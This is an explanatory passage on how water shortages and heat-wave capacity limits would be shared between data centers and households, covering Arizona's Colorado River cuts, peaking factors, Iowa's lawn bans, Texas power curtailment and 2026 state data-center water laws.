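The agricultural class loses all its water before other classes lose any, but it can absorb little of the new cut. CAP stopped most deliveries to non-tribal farms in 2022, according to the San Juan Daily Star. Cities therefore have to take cuts that farms used to absorb. CAP first estimated the cities' loss at 20%, then lowered it to 14% after finding other supplies.

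Tribes lose 10%, though under the federal rules a reserve in Lake Mead could replace up to a quarter of that loss if any water remains after the government meets its obligations under tribal water settlements. Even holders of high-priority rights depend on the canal to deliver their water. The Ak-Chin Indian Community, which farms 16,000 acres south of Phoenix, worries about how its water would arrive in the worst case.

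A data center on city water is in CAP's municipal and industrial class, like the homes around it. CAP ranks that class ahead of farms and doesn't put homes ahead of industry within it.

### Water in the bank

Arizona has spent decades storing river water underground for a shortage like this one. The Arizona Water Banking Authority, a state agency, holds credits for much of that water. A city that receives credits can pump a matching volume from its wells.

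State law requires the authority to distribute credits bought with certain property taxes "to the extent necessary to meet the demands" of CAP's municipal and industrial users. The authority hasn't decided whether that means replacing the whole reduction or only the part that leaves a city short of what it needs. Suppose a city is entitled to 100 units, normally uses 80 and now receives 86. It has lost 14 units but still has more than it uses. Giving it 14 units of credits would leave fewer credits for a city that was short, or for a later year.

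Through 2026, the authority's policy was to cover all reductions. If it kept doing so and the cuts grew, its credits could run out quickly. In 2023 it estimated how long the credits would last if it replaced 20% or 100% of the canal water that cities were projected to need.

| Area | Replacing 20% | Replacing 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 20.5 years | 4.2 years |
| Pinal County area | 28.7 years | 5.9 years |
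| Tucson | 13.9 years | 2.8 years |

The authority has used a 20% limit as a planning assumption, but its commission hasn't adopted it. The authority has no wells, so its credits are useful only to a city that can pump the water or arrange for someone else to pump it.

### Phoenix in 2027

Phoenix gets about 40% of its drinking water from the Colorado River, 58% from the Salt and Verde rivers and 2% from groundwater, according to the City of Phoenix's *Phoenix Prepared as Federal Framework Outlines Potential Cuts*. The city has also stored about 700,000 acre-feet of water underground near Phoenix and Tucson, and it has around 20 working wells and plans about 10 more.

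How much river water Phoenix will lose is uncertain. In June, CAP estimated a 14% cut to municipal water, but Focal News' *Phoenix to Enter Stage 2 Drought Warning in January* (2026) reports that the city's deliveries could fall by roughly 30%. The higher figure may include water the city holds in lower-priority classes.

The table shows the effects of both figures, and of a complete loss of canal water, in acre-feet a year. It is based on three assumptions: Phoenix normally supplies 300,000 acre-feet, customers use 5% less water, and each of the 20 wells can provide an extra 2,000 acre-feet.

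| Cut to canal supply | Water lost | Gap after customers save 5% | Gap after pumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 16,800 | 1,800 | 0 |
| 30% | 36,000 | 21,000 | 0 |
| 100% | 120,000 | 105,000 | 65,000 |

Phoenix could cover either of the first two cuts with its wells even if customers saved no water. Customer savings may fall short, since even mandatory limits saved Denver much less water than it wanted. If Phoenix lost 36,000 acre-feet every year and replaced all of it from storage, 700,000 acre-feet of stored water would last about 19 years.

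A complete loss of Colorado River water would leave Phoenix 65,000 acre-feet short, about 22% of its normal supply. Most of the city's stored water would still be underground because Phoenix couldn't pump it fast enough. The water stored near Tucson would be especially hard to use. The simplest way to recover it is for Tucson to pump it and let Phoenix take some of Tucson's canal water in exchange, which would be impossible if the canal were empty.

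Phoenix has also built a pipeline, for about $300 million, that can carry Salt and Verde River water to northern neighborhoods that used to depend on the Colorado. The pipeline doesn't add to the city's total supply. Three planned purification plants should add more than 50,000 acre-feet a year within a decade, but not in time for 2027.

#### What Stage 2 asks of a data center

Phoenix is preparing to enter Stage 2 of its drought plan in January 2027 and ask for a voluntary 5% reduction in water use (Johnson, 2026, *Phoenix Stage 2 drought plan*). Either of the smaller cuts in the example would fit this stage. The city hasn't announced mandatory limits on lawns or cooling, though a complete loss of canal water would presumably require them.

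Focal News reports a surcharge of $2.10 per unit on use above monthly thresholds. Phoenix bills in units of 748 gallons, so a household that exceeded its threshold by 5 units would pay an extra $10.50. A data center that used as much as CoreSite's planned Denver campus, 235,000 gallons a day, would pay at most about $20,000 a month. One using 2 million gallons a day would pay up to about $168,000 a month. These sums might persuade an operator to fix an inefficient cooling tower, but probably not to replace its cooling system.

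A small town with fewer alternatives could face a harder choice much sooner. Cave Creek, a community of about 5,000 people outside Phoenix, relies heavily on the Colorado River. It has capped growth, revived old wells and made deals for more water, but its mayor fears this won't be enough, as Yu and Pineda (2026) report in *Colorado River plan to cut water amid drought brings uncertainty*.

### The 100-year rule

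Arizona's assured water supply rule requires developers of new subdivisions (generally six or more lots) to show that they have enough water for 100 years. The rule applies in the state's active management areas, where Arizona regulates groundwater most closely. These areas include Phoenix and Tucson. Developers must show that the water will be clean enough to use and physically and legally available for the full 100 years, and that they can pay for the necessary infrastructure. Any groundwater use must also fit the area's management goals.

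A developer can get a certificate for its own project or a commitment of service from a city or utility that the state has designated as having a 100-year water supply. Phoenix, Tucson, Mesa and Scottsdale all have that designation, and their service areas hold most of central Arizona's data centers.

Data centers usually aren't subdivisions, so an owner doesn't need a certificate to build one. If a data center buys water from a designated city, the city has to count that use against its 100-year supply, which leaves less for future homes. If it pumps its own water in an active management area, it generally needs a groundwater right or an industrial permit. Outside those areas, Arizona has far fewer limits on pumping.

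This difference became important in 2023, when the state projected that groundwater around Phoenix would fall about 4% short of demand over the next century. It stopped approving new subdivisions that relied on that groundwater alone. The restriction didn't cover data centers, so a company might be able to build one where a homebuilder could not get approval for houses.

A housing developer without river water can also join the Central Arizona Groundwater Replenishment District. The developer's homes use groundwater, and the district puts water back into the aquifer to offset much of the pumping. More than 311,000 lots belong to the district, according to *More Elusive Than Ever*, an analysis of its latest plan. The district has supplies of about 77,000 acre-feet a year, and the analysis forecasts cuts to about half of them year after year. Residents could keep pumping during a shortage,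 but the district would have to buy replacement water, probably at a higher price, or fall behind on refilling the aquifer.

The 100-year rule controls whether a developer can build homes, but it doesn't give those homes priority over other customers once they are connected. Tucson reviews new large water users under a separate ordinance, which also doesn't set their priority in a drought.

### Did data centers cause the shortage?

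Tucson Weekly's *'No Extra Water'* (2026) reports that researchers say data centers are not currently responsible for the Colorado River shortage. The researchers caution that each facility's water use is hard to establish. Without that data, we cannot calculate data centers' exact share of Arizona's water, but national figures show that they could not have caused a cut this large.

If all U.S. data centers had been in Arizona in 2023, the roughly 52,000 acre-feet of water they used directly would have equaled only 7% of the state's 760,000 acre-foot cut. The industry's higher estimate for 2025, 39 billion gallons, would raise that to about 16%. The river has been in drought for 26 years, and the winter of 2025–26 had the lowest snowpack on record. By August, Lakes Powell and Mead together held 12.5 million acre-feet, less than at any time since Powell began filling in 1963.

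Phoenix-area data centers use relatively little water on site, but generating their power takes much more, as Hager (2026) explains in *Arizona data centers drive up water demand*. Utilities don't have to report much about their water use, so the indirect total is even less certain than the on-site figure. Not all of that water comes from the Colorado River, since the Palo Verde nuclear plant west of Phoenix cools its reactors with treated wastewater. A city that cut off a data center's water would save only what the data center used on site.

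That saving could still matter to a city, though it would make almost no difference to the level of Lake Mead. A data center using 2 million gallons a day takes about 2,240 acre-feet a year, which is more than the 1,800 acre-feet Phoenix would still be short in the example after a 14% canal cut and a 5% saving by customers.

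## Who would lose water in a heat wave?

Households would probably have to stop watering their lawns first in a heat wave, as they do in a drought. Few utilities have decided whose water they would cut next. There appears to be no documented case of a utility ordering a data center to use less cooling water in a heat emergency.

In a heat wave, a city often runs short of treatment and pipe capacity, even if it has plenty of water.

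### Why a full reservoir may not help

Reservoir water has to pass through a treatment plant, pumps and pipes before anyone can drink it, and each has a daily limit. If customers want 11 million gallons a day and the plant can treat only 10 million, another billion gallons in the reservoir won't help. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in a review of research on data centers and water. Tanks of treated water can cover a few hours of extra demand, but the utility has to refill them, usually overnight. In a long heat wave, it may not have enough spare capacity to do so.

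When demand exceeds capacity, pressure falls, often first on high ground and at the far ends of the system. If pressure falls too far, fire hydrants may not work properly and contaminated water can seep into the pipes. A utility therefore has to reduce demand before demand reaches capacity.

There may be little time to act. In Des Moines, Iowa, daily demand rose 53% in eight days, from 57.9 million gallons on June 1, 2021 to 88.6 million on June 9, according to Des Moines Water Works' *Water Shortage Plan Update/Progress* (2021).

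Data centers that evaporate water need the most of it on hot days. Akinade and colleagues note that in hot climates, demand for cooling, household demand and strain on the power grid all peak together, often while rivers are low.

### How sharply does a data center's demand peak?

A customer's peaking factor is its highest daily water use divided by its average daily use. For ordinary customers as a group, it is typically 1.5 to 2.5. Han and colleagues estimate that data centers' peaking factors generally range from 3 to 10, and they found a planned site with a factor above 30.

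| Site | Peaking factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix data center with cooling towers | At least 2.2 | Estimated from monthly figures |
| Iowa data center with dry cooling and some evaporation | At least 6.5 | Estimated from monthly figures |
| Campus in Leesburg, Virginia | About 8 | Water allocation compared with the operator's regional average |
| Data centers served by Prince William Water, Virginia | 10 | Measured in 2024 |
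| Planned Wisconsin campus | More than 30 | Developer's planned peak and average |

The cooling system explains much of the difference. Cooling towers evaporate water for most of the year. A data center that mainly uses dry cooling may need water for only 5 to 15% of the year, or up to 40% in a hot climate. The Wisconsin campus's operator expects to use water for cooling for at most 480 hours a year. The campus would use about 23,000 gallons a day on average, but the operator wants 700,000 gallons for the peak day.

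A data center's peak depends on its average use as well as its peaking factor. One that averages 0.8 MGD with a factor of 2.25 peaks at 1.8 MGD, and so does one that averages 0.3 MGD with a factor of 6. The first uses nearly three times as much water in a year, but both need the same treatment and pipe capacity.

Most of these factors are estimates because operators rarely publish their daily use. For the Iowa site, Han and colleagues divided the highest month's use by the monthly average, which gave 4.3. They then multiplied by 1.5, a minimum adjustment that regulators use to convert monthly figures to daily ones. Britain's Environment Agency also found a summer peak in meter data from about 200 data centers, according to Alexander (2026), *Data centres cooling drives heatwave demand*.

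Meta's data center campus in Lebanon, Indiana, has secured 8 million gallons per day (MGD) of water capacity. Its agreement gives an average of 4 MGD, which would make the peaking factor, the ratio of peak to average use, only 2. But Han and colleagues calculate from Meta's other U.S. sites that the campus would average no more than 1.27 MGD, for a factor of at least 6.3. The full 8 MGD may not be available until 2031.

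Many water systems have less than that to spare. In a 2006 federal survey, systems serving 100,001 to 500,000 people could treat an average of 3.86 MGD more than they needed on their peak day. Han and colleagues doubt that the situation has improved since then. They estimate that a data center with 100 megawatts (MW) of servers needs 0.5 to 2.5 MGD of capacity for evaporative cooling, and potentially more than 5 MGD in a hot climate. In Newton County, Georgia, where a developer asked for about 6 MGD, a water official said "we just don't have the water."

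The strain on a local water system depends heavily on its size. Akinade and colleagues compared ten U.S. sites and found that a single data center on its peak day would evaporate water equal to between 0.2% and 134% of the local utility's delivery capacity. At the upper end, the utility could not supply the data center even if it cut off every other customer.

### How much new capacity would data centers need?

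Han and colleagues project that U.S. data centers will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons per day (MGD) of new water capacity between 2024 and 2030 if they use as much water per unit of computing energy as in 2024. If they cut that rate by 10% a year, the projection falls to 227 to 604 MGD. For comparison, New York City supplies about 1,000 MGD on an average day.

The researchers estimated water use per unit of energy from the 2024 sustainability reports of twelve operators. They multiplied it by projected growth in computing, based on a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecast that data centers' total electricity use will grow by 13 to 27% a year. They then converted average daily withdrawals into peak demand with a peaking factor of 4.5. In the low-growth case, average withdrawals rise from 68 to 223 million gallons per day (MGD). Multiplying the increase of 155 MGD by 4.5 gives about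 697 MGD of added peak demand.

The choice of 4.5 as the peaking factor matters a lot because the result is directly proportional to it. The evidence for 4.5 comes partly from northern Virginia, where a regional study put the combined peaking factor of many data centers at 3.5 to 3.7. Han and colleagues note that a 25% planning margin raises this to about 4.5. Without the margin, a factor of 3.6 would reduce the main projection to roughly 560 to 1,160 MGD.

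The lower projection may be too optimistic for a different reason. It holds the peaking factor at 4.5 while data centers use less water per unit of energy. But an operator that uses dry cooling in mild weather can save water over the year and still need just as much on the hottest day. Its average use would fall and its peaking factor would rise, so the utility would have to reserve the same capacity. Han and colleagues acknowledge that using evaporation only on hot days tends to raise the factor.

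The data also cover some types of data centers better than others. The five largest operators in the sample represent about 86% of computing at the biggest technology companies' own data centers, but the other seven represent only about 22% of computing at data centers that rent space to customers. The study assumes that smaller data centers use no water, which lowers its totals.

Finally, the totals add up local needs that won't all occur on the same day, since Phoenix and Virginia don't have their hottest weather at the same time. Some utilities also already have spare capacity. The projection therefore estimates how much capacity data centers would have to reserve, rather than how much water the country would use on one day or how much new capacity utilities would build.

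### A shortfall on the hottest day

Suppose a small system can deliver 10 MGD. On the hottest day of the year, its other customers need 9 MGD. A data center that averages 0.3 MGD needs 1.8 MGD that day, so total demand is 10.8 MGD and the system is 0.8 MGD short. The table shows three ways to close the gap.

| Rule | Cut to other customers | Cut to data center |
|---|---|---|
| Pro rata rationing | 0.67 MGD (7.4%) | 0.13 MGD (7.4%) |
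| Data center cut first | 0 | 0.8 MGD (44%) |
| Lawn watering cut first | 0.8 MGD (8.9%) | Almost none |

Under pro rata rationing, customers other than the data center provide five-sixths of the savings. They could reasonably object that without the data center, the system would have had 1 MGD to spare. The data center's owner could answer that the system would also have had water to spare without lawn watering. If lawns take 40% of the other customers' water that day, or 3.6 MGD, cutting lawn watering by 22% would eliminate the shortage.

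The pro rata result also depends on the baseline, which in the table is each customer's demand that day. Suppose the city instead divided the water in proportion to each customer's average use over the year, and the other customers averaged 5 MGD. Their share of the 10 MGD would be 9.4 MGD, more than the 9 MGD they need. The data center would get the remaining 1 MGD, the same as if the city had cut it first.

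A utility is supposed to prevent this kind of shortfall before it connects a new customer. In California, a system that can't meet its highest daily demand, its highest hourly demand and the flow needed for firefighting must request a moratorium on new connections until it can. A shortfall can still happen if a pump fails, a heat wave is worse than planners expected, or poor water quality slows treatment. Another 0.8 MGD of capacity would cost $8 million to $32 million, based on Han and colleagues' estimate of $10 million to $40 million per MGD, and would probably take years to build.

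### Why a priority call would not help

A priority call could bring more river water to the city's intake, but in this example the plant would still deliver only 10 MGD, because the city already has more river water than it can treat.

A call can also take too long to help in a heat wave. Texas regulators took weeks to respond to Dow's first call on the Brazos. State powers to reallocate water in an emergency wouldn't add treatment capacity either, although they could help a city whose usual source had failed.

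Curtailing a data center that has its own well or river intake wouldn't help in a capacity shortage either, because the data center doesn't use the city's treatment plant or pipes. Only data centers on the same system as households compete with them for that capacity. In a drought, though, water from a private well or intake could still matter.

### What a utility can do within hours

The quickest step is to ask people, by text message or on the news, to use less water. The utility can't be sure how many will respond, so it may also ban outdoor watering.

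Operators can also lower the pressure in parts of the system, which reduces the flow from taps, sprinklers and leaks. But they have to keep enough pressure for hydrants, upper floors and homes on high ground. If only one neighborhood is short of water, they may be able to supply it from another tank or pump station.

The utility can reduce one large customer's water use by partly closing a valve or limiting the flow through its meter. In the example, limiting the data center to 1 MGD, or about 694 gallons a minute, would close the whole gap without relying on thousands of households to respond to an appeal. The utility would need authority under its rules or the customer's contract, and it should leave any separate supply for fire sprinklers open. It should also notify the data center beforehand, because servers can overheat quickly if their cooling fails.

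### Central Iowa's lawn bans

The closest documented case is in Iowa, where Central Iowa Water Works, a regional authority that supplies more than 600,000 people, banned lawn watering in June 2025 and June 2026 although it had enough water in its rivers and reservoirs. Nitrate, a pollutant that comes mainly from farms, had reached such high levels that the authority's treatment plants had to slow down or use extra treatment, according to its *Why has CIWW implemented a lawn watering ban?* (2026). Summer demand was rising at the same time. Pollution rather than heat had reduced treatment capacity, but the authority faced the same choice about whom to restrict.

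Central Iowa Water Works' *Amended and Restated Water Use Plan* (2026) allows a lawn watering ban when expected peak demand exceeds 90% of what the plants can treat that day. Demand passed that level in early June. The head of Des Moines Water Works estimated that it would have reached 98% the next day without a ban, according to Iowa Public Radio's *High nitrate levels prompt a lawn watering ban for 600,000 people* (2026).

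The June 8 order, announced by Central Iowa Water Works (2026), banned almost all lawn watering by homes, businesses and governments. Under the plan, a customer who waters a lawn again within 48 hours of a warning loses water service. The order only encouraged people to save water indoors. It didn't restrict cooling, so a data center that stopped watering its lawn could have kept evaporating as much water as it needed. On July 20, the authority replaced the ban with a request to halve lawn watering.

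So the order spared data centers in practice, but it also spared every other business that used water indoors. Axios' *Data centers are not to blame for central Iowa water crisis* (2025) reports that daily use in the suburb of West Des Moines fell from 12.6 million gallons to about 7.8 million in four days after the 2025 ban began. Five Microsoft data centers there used up to 11.5 million gallons a month for cooling, or about 380,000 gallons a day. Shutting off all of that water first would have saved about 8% as much as the ban did, which would not have solved the problem.

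Christina Murphy, who runs the West Des Moines utility, said the region would have needed the ban even without the data centers. Her figures support this, since data centers accounted for only 2 to 7% of the city's demand. A town like the one in the example, where a data center accounts for 17% of demand on the hottest day, could be one that wouldn't need a ban without the data center.

Residents gave up green lawns in 2025. Des Moines also temporarily closed its 18 spraygrounds, which offer free relief from the heat, according to Axios' *Why spraygrounds aren't to blame for our water crisis* (2025). The city reduced pool admission to $2 or less to compensate. In a real heat wave, closing places where people cool off could endanger their health.

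In 2022, West Des Moines' water utility said it would consider more data centers only if they could significantly reduce peak water use. Microsoft's sixth data center there went ahead after the company redesigned it. Microsoft says its data centers in the city can use outside air for most of the year, and that it works with utilities to avoid straining the supply when it needs water, according to Axios' *The three largest water users in West Des Moines* (2026). That promise includes no published limit on its water use for days when the water plants are at capacity.

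The last stage of the authority's plan could affect a data center much more. It would give each member utility a water ration and charge ten times the normal rate for anything above it. The plan justifies this stage by the water it would save if use stayed close to the average for off-peak months. If a member utility held each customer close to its own off-peak average, a data center that evaporates water only in hot weather would lose nearly all of its cooling water. The plan leaves that decision to the utilities and doesn't mention data centers.

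Other disputes are less closely tied to a heat emergency. In July 2026 a Virginia woman complained in a widely shared video that her county, which has about 50 data centers, was asking residents to save both power and water in hot weather, according to The Daily Dot's *Woman Calls Out Data Centers Amid Water Conservation Push* (2026). The state appealed for water savings because of drought. In Britain, Thames Water has reportedly discussed restricting data centers' water use on the hottest days, but that does not mean it has imposed a restriction.

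### What can a data center do with less water?

Many data centers that evaporate water only on hot days already have dry coolers, but the city would cut their water during a heat wave, when dry cooling works worst.

A dry cooler can't cool water below the temperature of the outside air, but an evaporative system can, especially when the air is dry. Han and colleagues put the typical temperature of the water that cools servers at about 29°C (84°F) for air-cooled servers and 40°C (104°F) for liquid-cooled ones. On a 110°F afternoon in Phoenix, a dry cooler could not reach either temperature, so the data center would need mechanical chillers, which work like large air conditioners and use much more electricity. Without enough chillers, it would have to reduce its computing.

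New AI data centers have an advantage because liquid-cooled servers can run on warmer water. But about 20% or more of the heat from a rack of these servers still goes into the air, and removing that heat takes colder water.

A data center could also draw on its own tank. In the example, the tank would have to hold 800,000 gallons for each day of the shortage, or 4 million gallons for a five-day heat wave and 24 million for a month. Han and colleagues consider tanks useful for smoothing demand over a few hours but expensive for heat waves that last weeks.

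The remaining choice is to produce less heat. An operator with sites in several regions can move some work to a cooler place. It can also postpone jobs that aren't urgent, such as some AI training. It has less freedom with services people are using. A company that rents space to other firms may be unable to pause those firms' computing unless its contracts allow it.

### How much electricity does dry cooling cost?

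Amazon says evaporative cooling at its planned Louisiana campuses will cut electricity demand by 25 to 35% at the summer peak, according to a company statement quoted by Han and colleagues. Drawing on industry disclosures, they report a wider range of 10 to 35% at the summer peak. The difference over a whole year is smaller. In Nevada, one company's data center that relies mainly on non-evaporative cooling uses 6.4 to 10.2% more energy for the same computing than another of its sites that relies heavily on evaporation.

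Suppose the data center in the example has 100 MW of servers and draws 110 MW in total when it cools by evaporating water. If Amazon's percentages apply to the whole site, running it without water would take about 147 to 169 MW. If the extra power is proportional to the water lost, making up for the 44% shortfall would add about 16 to 26 MW. In their own cost comparison, Han and colleagues use a more cautious peak saving of 15% of the servers' power, which would reduce the addition to about 7 MW.

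The range is wide because climate and equipment differ, and perhaps because companies measure different things. Even the low figure matters on a day when the grid has little spare capacity.

Evaporation can also be a fairly cheap way to reduce peak power demand. Han and colleagues estimate that water capacity for 100 MW of servers costs $12.5 million to $62.5 million. That water capacity could avoid the need for about 30 MW of power capacity, after allowing for the reserves that data centers keep. Generators of that size would cost $37.2 million in the South and $70.9 million in the Northeast, excluding long-distance power lines. A utility that cut a data center's water on the hottest day would lose that reduction in power demand when the grid needed it.

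### Texas can cut a data center's power

In Senate Bill 6 (2025), the Texas Legislature gave the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, much clearer powers over data centers than most western water utilities have. Once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it can have utilities order large customers to run their backup generators or use less power. According to COMPASS (2025), a University of Texas program, this rule applies to sites whose backup generators can supply at least half of their demand.

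If that isn't enough, ERCOT may have to order blackouts to keep the grid from collapsing. Texas Senate Bill 6 requires that utilities be able to cut off large customers that connected to high-voltage lines after December 31, 2025, unless those customers are critical, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. The law also creates a voluntary program that pays customers of 75 MW or more to reduce demand when given at least 24 hours' notice, according to Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*.

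The rules are stricter for a data center that connects beside an existing power plant. In July 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a 260 MW data center beside a wind farm on the condition that it can stop drawing power within 30 minutes of an emergency order. It gets no compensation for these shutdowns, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*. ERCOT must give 60 minutes' notice when practicable. The developer objected that sudden shutdowns could damage servers and lose data, but the commission answered that the company had accepted this risk in return for a faster connection.

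A water utility could make the same bargain through an interruptible contract, but no comparable Texas law makes data centers take water cuts first. Texas can order a data center to reduce its power use before homes lose electricity, but a city that reads state law as Corpus Christi does must cut the data center's water by the same percentage as everyone else's.

### When water and power orders conflict

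A city and a grid operator could both order a data center to cut back on the same afternoon. Whether the orders conflict depends on how the data center responds.

| Order | Response | Demand on the grid | Demand for city water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use less water | Switch to dry cooling | Rises | Falls |
| Use less water | Pause computing | Falls | Falls |
| Use less power | Run backup generators | Falls | About the same |
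| Use less power | Pause computing | Falls | Falls |
| Use less power | Evaporate more water instead of running chillers | Falls | Rises |

Suppose the city limits the data center in the example to 1 MGD at noon, and the data center switches part of its cooling to chillers. That adds 7 to 26 MW of demand. At 5 p.m. the grid operator orders it to stop drawing power. Its generators would then have to run the chillers as well as the servers, and generators that can supply only half the site would not be enough. Senate Bill 6 doesn't override emissions limits, which may restrict how long the generators can run.

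Pausing some of the computing is the only response in the table that reduces demand on both the water system and the power grid. It also costs the data center's operator the most in lost business, so an operator with a choice will probably try dry cooling or generators first. A city that wants to avoid making a blackout more likely would have to consult the grid operator before limiting a data center's water.

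Texas officials may soon know more about where the two peaks could coincide. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers waiting to connect to the grid. Each developer must report how it will get its power and how much water it plans to use, including its annual and peak use. The audit doesn't determine which order a data center should follow.

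## Which reforms would change the order of cuts?

Only a few reforms would move households ahead of data centers in a shortage. A state could protect a minimum supply for homes, or rank domestic use above older industrial rights during a drought. A utility could sell cooling water on terms that let it cut off data centers before homes. The data center laws that Idaho, Utah and California passed in 2026 limit where cooling water can come from, make developers pay for pipes, or collect information, but they include none of these reforms.

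| Reform | Where it stands | Effect on the order of cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Household minimum | California has used one in temporary drought rules | Puts basic home use first |
| Mandatory interruptible service for cooling | Absent from the 2026 laws in Idaho, Utah and California | Puts cooling behind other city uses |
| Ban on evaporative cooling with a company's own water | Law in Idaho | Indirect: moves some data centers into a city's line |
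| Efficiency limit | Failed in Colorado | None, but lowers demand |
| Developer-funded capacity | Law in California | None, but adds pipes and treatment |
| Drought plan for each new data center | Law in California, from 2028 | None unless a city or utility enforces the plan |
| Reporting | Law in Utah and California | None |

### Three reforms in one shortage

Suppose a drought leaves the town of 50,000 with 6 MGD instead of its usual 8, and the town rations water pro rata. The table shows the effect of one reform of each kind, in MGD, if the data center uses all its water for cooling and the efficiency limit halves its normal use.

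| Reform | Homes (normally 4) | Other customers (normally 2) | Data center (normally 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Reporting law | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Efficiency limit | 3.43 | 1.71 | 0.86 |
| Mandatory interruptible service | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Reporting doesn't change the outcome for homes. The efficiency limit helps them somewhat, because it lowers the demand the town has to ration from 8 MGD to 7. But if the town has sold the saved 1 MGD to another large customer, homes are back to 3. Interruptible service spares homes completely.

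A household minimum would not help here. At 55 gallons per person per day, the figure California has used, it would guarantee the town's homes 2.75 MGD, and pro rata rationing already gives them 3 MGD. The minimum would matter only if the town's supply fell below 5.5 MGD. With a supply of 4 MGD, homes would get 2 MGD under pro rata rationing, 2.67 MGD under interruptible service, which stops the data center's water first, and 2.75 MGD with the minimum. Interruptible service therefore helps households more in a moderate shortage, and the minimum helps slightly more in this severe one.

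### Idaho sends evaporative cooling to city systems

Idaho's House Bill 895, which Governor Brad Little signed on April 2, 2026, has two parts. In the first, a set of findings that Anderson and Stellato reprint, the legislature declares that the water that data centers require conflicts with the local public interest, is contrary to conservation and will hurt the economy of the area it comes from. The director of the state water department is to "consider" these findings when a data center seeks a new water right or a transfer of an existing one, so a developer could still argue that they don't require a refusal.

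The Idaho Legislature's *Limitations on consumptive use* (2026) prohibits data centers that begin construction on or after July 1, 2026 from consuming water for cooling unless a municipal, water district, or water and sewer district system supplies it.

Representative Britt Raybould, a sponsor of the bill, told the Idaho Senate Resources & Environment Committee that a large evaporative system could consume up to 100 million gallons a year, while a closed loop needed about 100,000 gallons to replace losses. She said the bill encouraged data centers to adopt closed loops if they couldn't get water from a district, according to the committee's *Minutes* (2026). The rule has no minimum volume, so even those 100,000 gallons might count as consumption. Raybould said the state would decide what qualified.

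The law could move the competition into the systems that serve homes. A developer that wants evaporative cooling can no longer drill its own well or buy a farm's water right for it, but can still ask a city for water. In the river example, the city's other customers need 40 units. When the river carries 85, the outcome depends on where the data center gets its 10.

| Data center's source | Data center gets | City's other customers get |
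|---|---|---|
| Its own 2024 right | 0 | 25 |
| 10 units of the farm's 1890 right | 10 | 25 |
| The city, with no new water | 5 | 20 |
| The city, after it acquires the farm's 10 units | 7 | 28 |

Idaho's law rules out the first two arrangements for new evaporative cooling. If the data center joins the city system and brings no water, households and other customers do worse than under either of those arrangements. They do better only if the city gets additional senior water as part of the deal. It is unclear under the act whether the findings would count against a city that sought a transfer for that purpose. A new data center on city water would also add to the load on the treatment plant in a heat emergency.

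Anderson and Stellato call the law a uniquely western solution, though it lets data centers that use city water evaporate that water. The law's defenders can answer that a city can judge a project better than the state can, because the city can refuse service or demand dry cooling. That is true of a city with enough staff and the will to bargain, but the law doesn't require cities to ask data centers for anything.

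The Idaho Conservation League's *HB 895* (2026) supports the law as a proactive approach to water consumption. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a free-market policy group, rated the bill negatively on equal treatment under the law. The complaint has some force, since a food processor that evaporates the same volume faces no such ban. But water law has always treated uses differently, and companies can still build data centers anywhere if they don't consume water for cooling. A company that owns an old water right also keeps it, and can sell it or use it for something else.

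### What Utah and California will know

Utah's House Bill 76 applies to new data centers larger than 10,000 square feet whose operators intend to draw at least 75 acre-feet a year, or about 67,000 gallons a day. At least 90 days before construction, the operator must report the data center's location, its expected annual withdrawal and any plans for reuse, according to the Utah Division of Water Rights' *Large Data Center Water Use Reporting*. Once the site is running, the operator reports actual withdrawals each year, and the state publishes them by September 1. A company can keep some details confidential, but not the volume withdrawn. Data centers that were operating or under construction before July 1, 2026, are exempt.

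The operator must also tell the local water provider how much it expects to consume, so the provider can judge whether the location is suitable. This gives the provider a chance to negotiate drought terms before the data center is built. The statute doesn't require such terms, and the fine for an incomplete report is at most $100 a day, a negligible amount for a large operator.

Utah asks for annual withdrawals, which show little about water use during a heat wave. The planned Wisconsin campus would average about 26 acre-feet a year, so in Utah it would fall below the reporting threshold, even though it would use 700,000 gallons on its peak day.

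California's Assembly Bill 2619 requires a data center's owner to give the water supplier a good-faith estimate of the center's water use before applying for its first business license or permit. The estimate, made under penalty of perjury, must cover the maximum day, the maximum month and an average year, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 2619* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 21, 2026, a year after he vetoed a water-reporting proposal because he wanted to better understand its effects on businesses and consumers, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs New Restrictions on Data Center Development*.

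When renewing the license, the owner must report the past year's total water use and the type of cooling system. The owner need not report actual use on the peak day, so a city would have to check the peak-day estimate against its own meters. An earlier version of the bill also required owners to report the water used to generate the data center's electricity, but legislators removed that requirement.

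The act also changes shortage planning. California's urban water suppliers already had to prepare for six levels of shortage, from 10% or less to more than 50%, and estimate how much water each response would save. They must now include data centers' unrestricted demand in their annual comparison of supply and demand. The act doesn't rank customers, so a supplier could list interrupting cooling water among its responses or keep relying on limits on lawn watering.

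*Calif. legislature sends data center bills to governor* (Miller, 2026) reports that tech and business groups objected that California's bills unfairly singled out data centers. Singling them out makes sense at least for peak-day estimates, because their demand peaks so sharply. Utilities without reliable forecasts may build more capacity than customers ever use, according to *Efficiency of Large Commercial, Industrial, and Institutional Water Users* (California Assembly Committee on Water, Parks, and Wildlife, 2026).

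The committee's paper also describes an exemption that reporting won't remove. California's conservation targets exclude "process water," whose definition has expressly included water for cooling data centers since 2018. The state has spent years pressing suppliers to reduce household use while exempting cooling, the main use of water at a data center.

#### A drought plan without an enforcer

Assembly Bill 2469, a companion law that Newsom signed the same day, comes closer to changing the order of cuts. From January 1, 2028, a city or county may not approve a new data center, or an expansion that raises its peak water use, until the developer submits a "water scarcity plan." According to GovBuddy's *AB 2469* (2026), the plan must cover five levels of dryness, from abnormally dry to exceptional drought. It must include staged reductions in withdrawals and, where necessary, temporary cuts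 in computing.

A data center that followed a strict plan could give up water well before its neighbors had to. But the law only requires the developer to provide a plan. The law doesn't set the size of the reductions, compare them with other customers' reductions or penalize an operator that ignores them. A city that wanted to rely on the plan could write it into the permit or the water contract.

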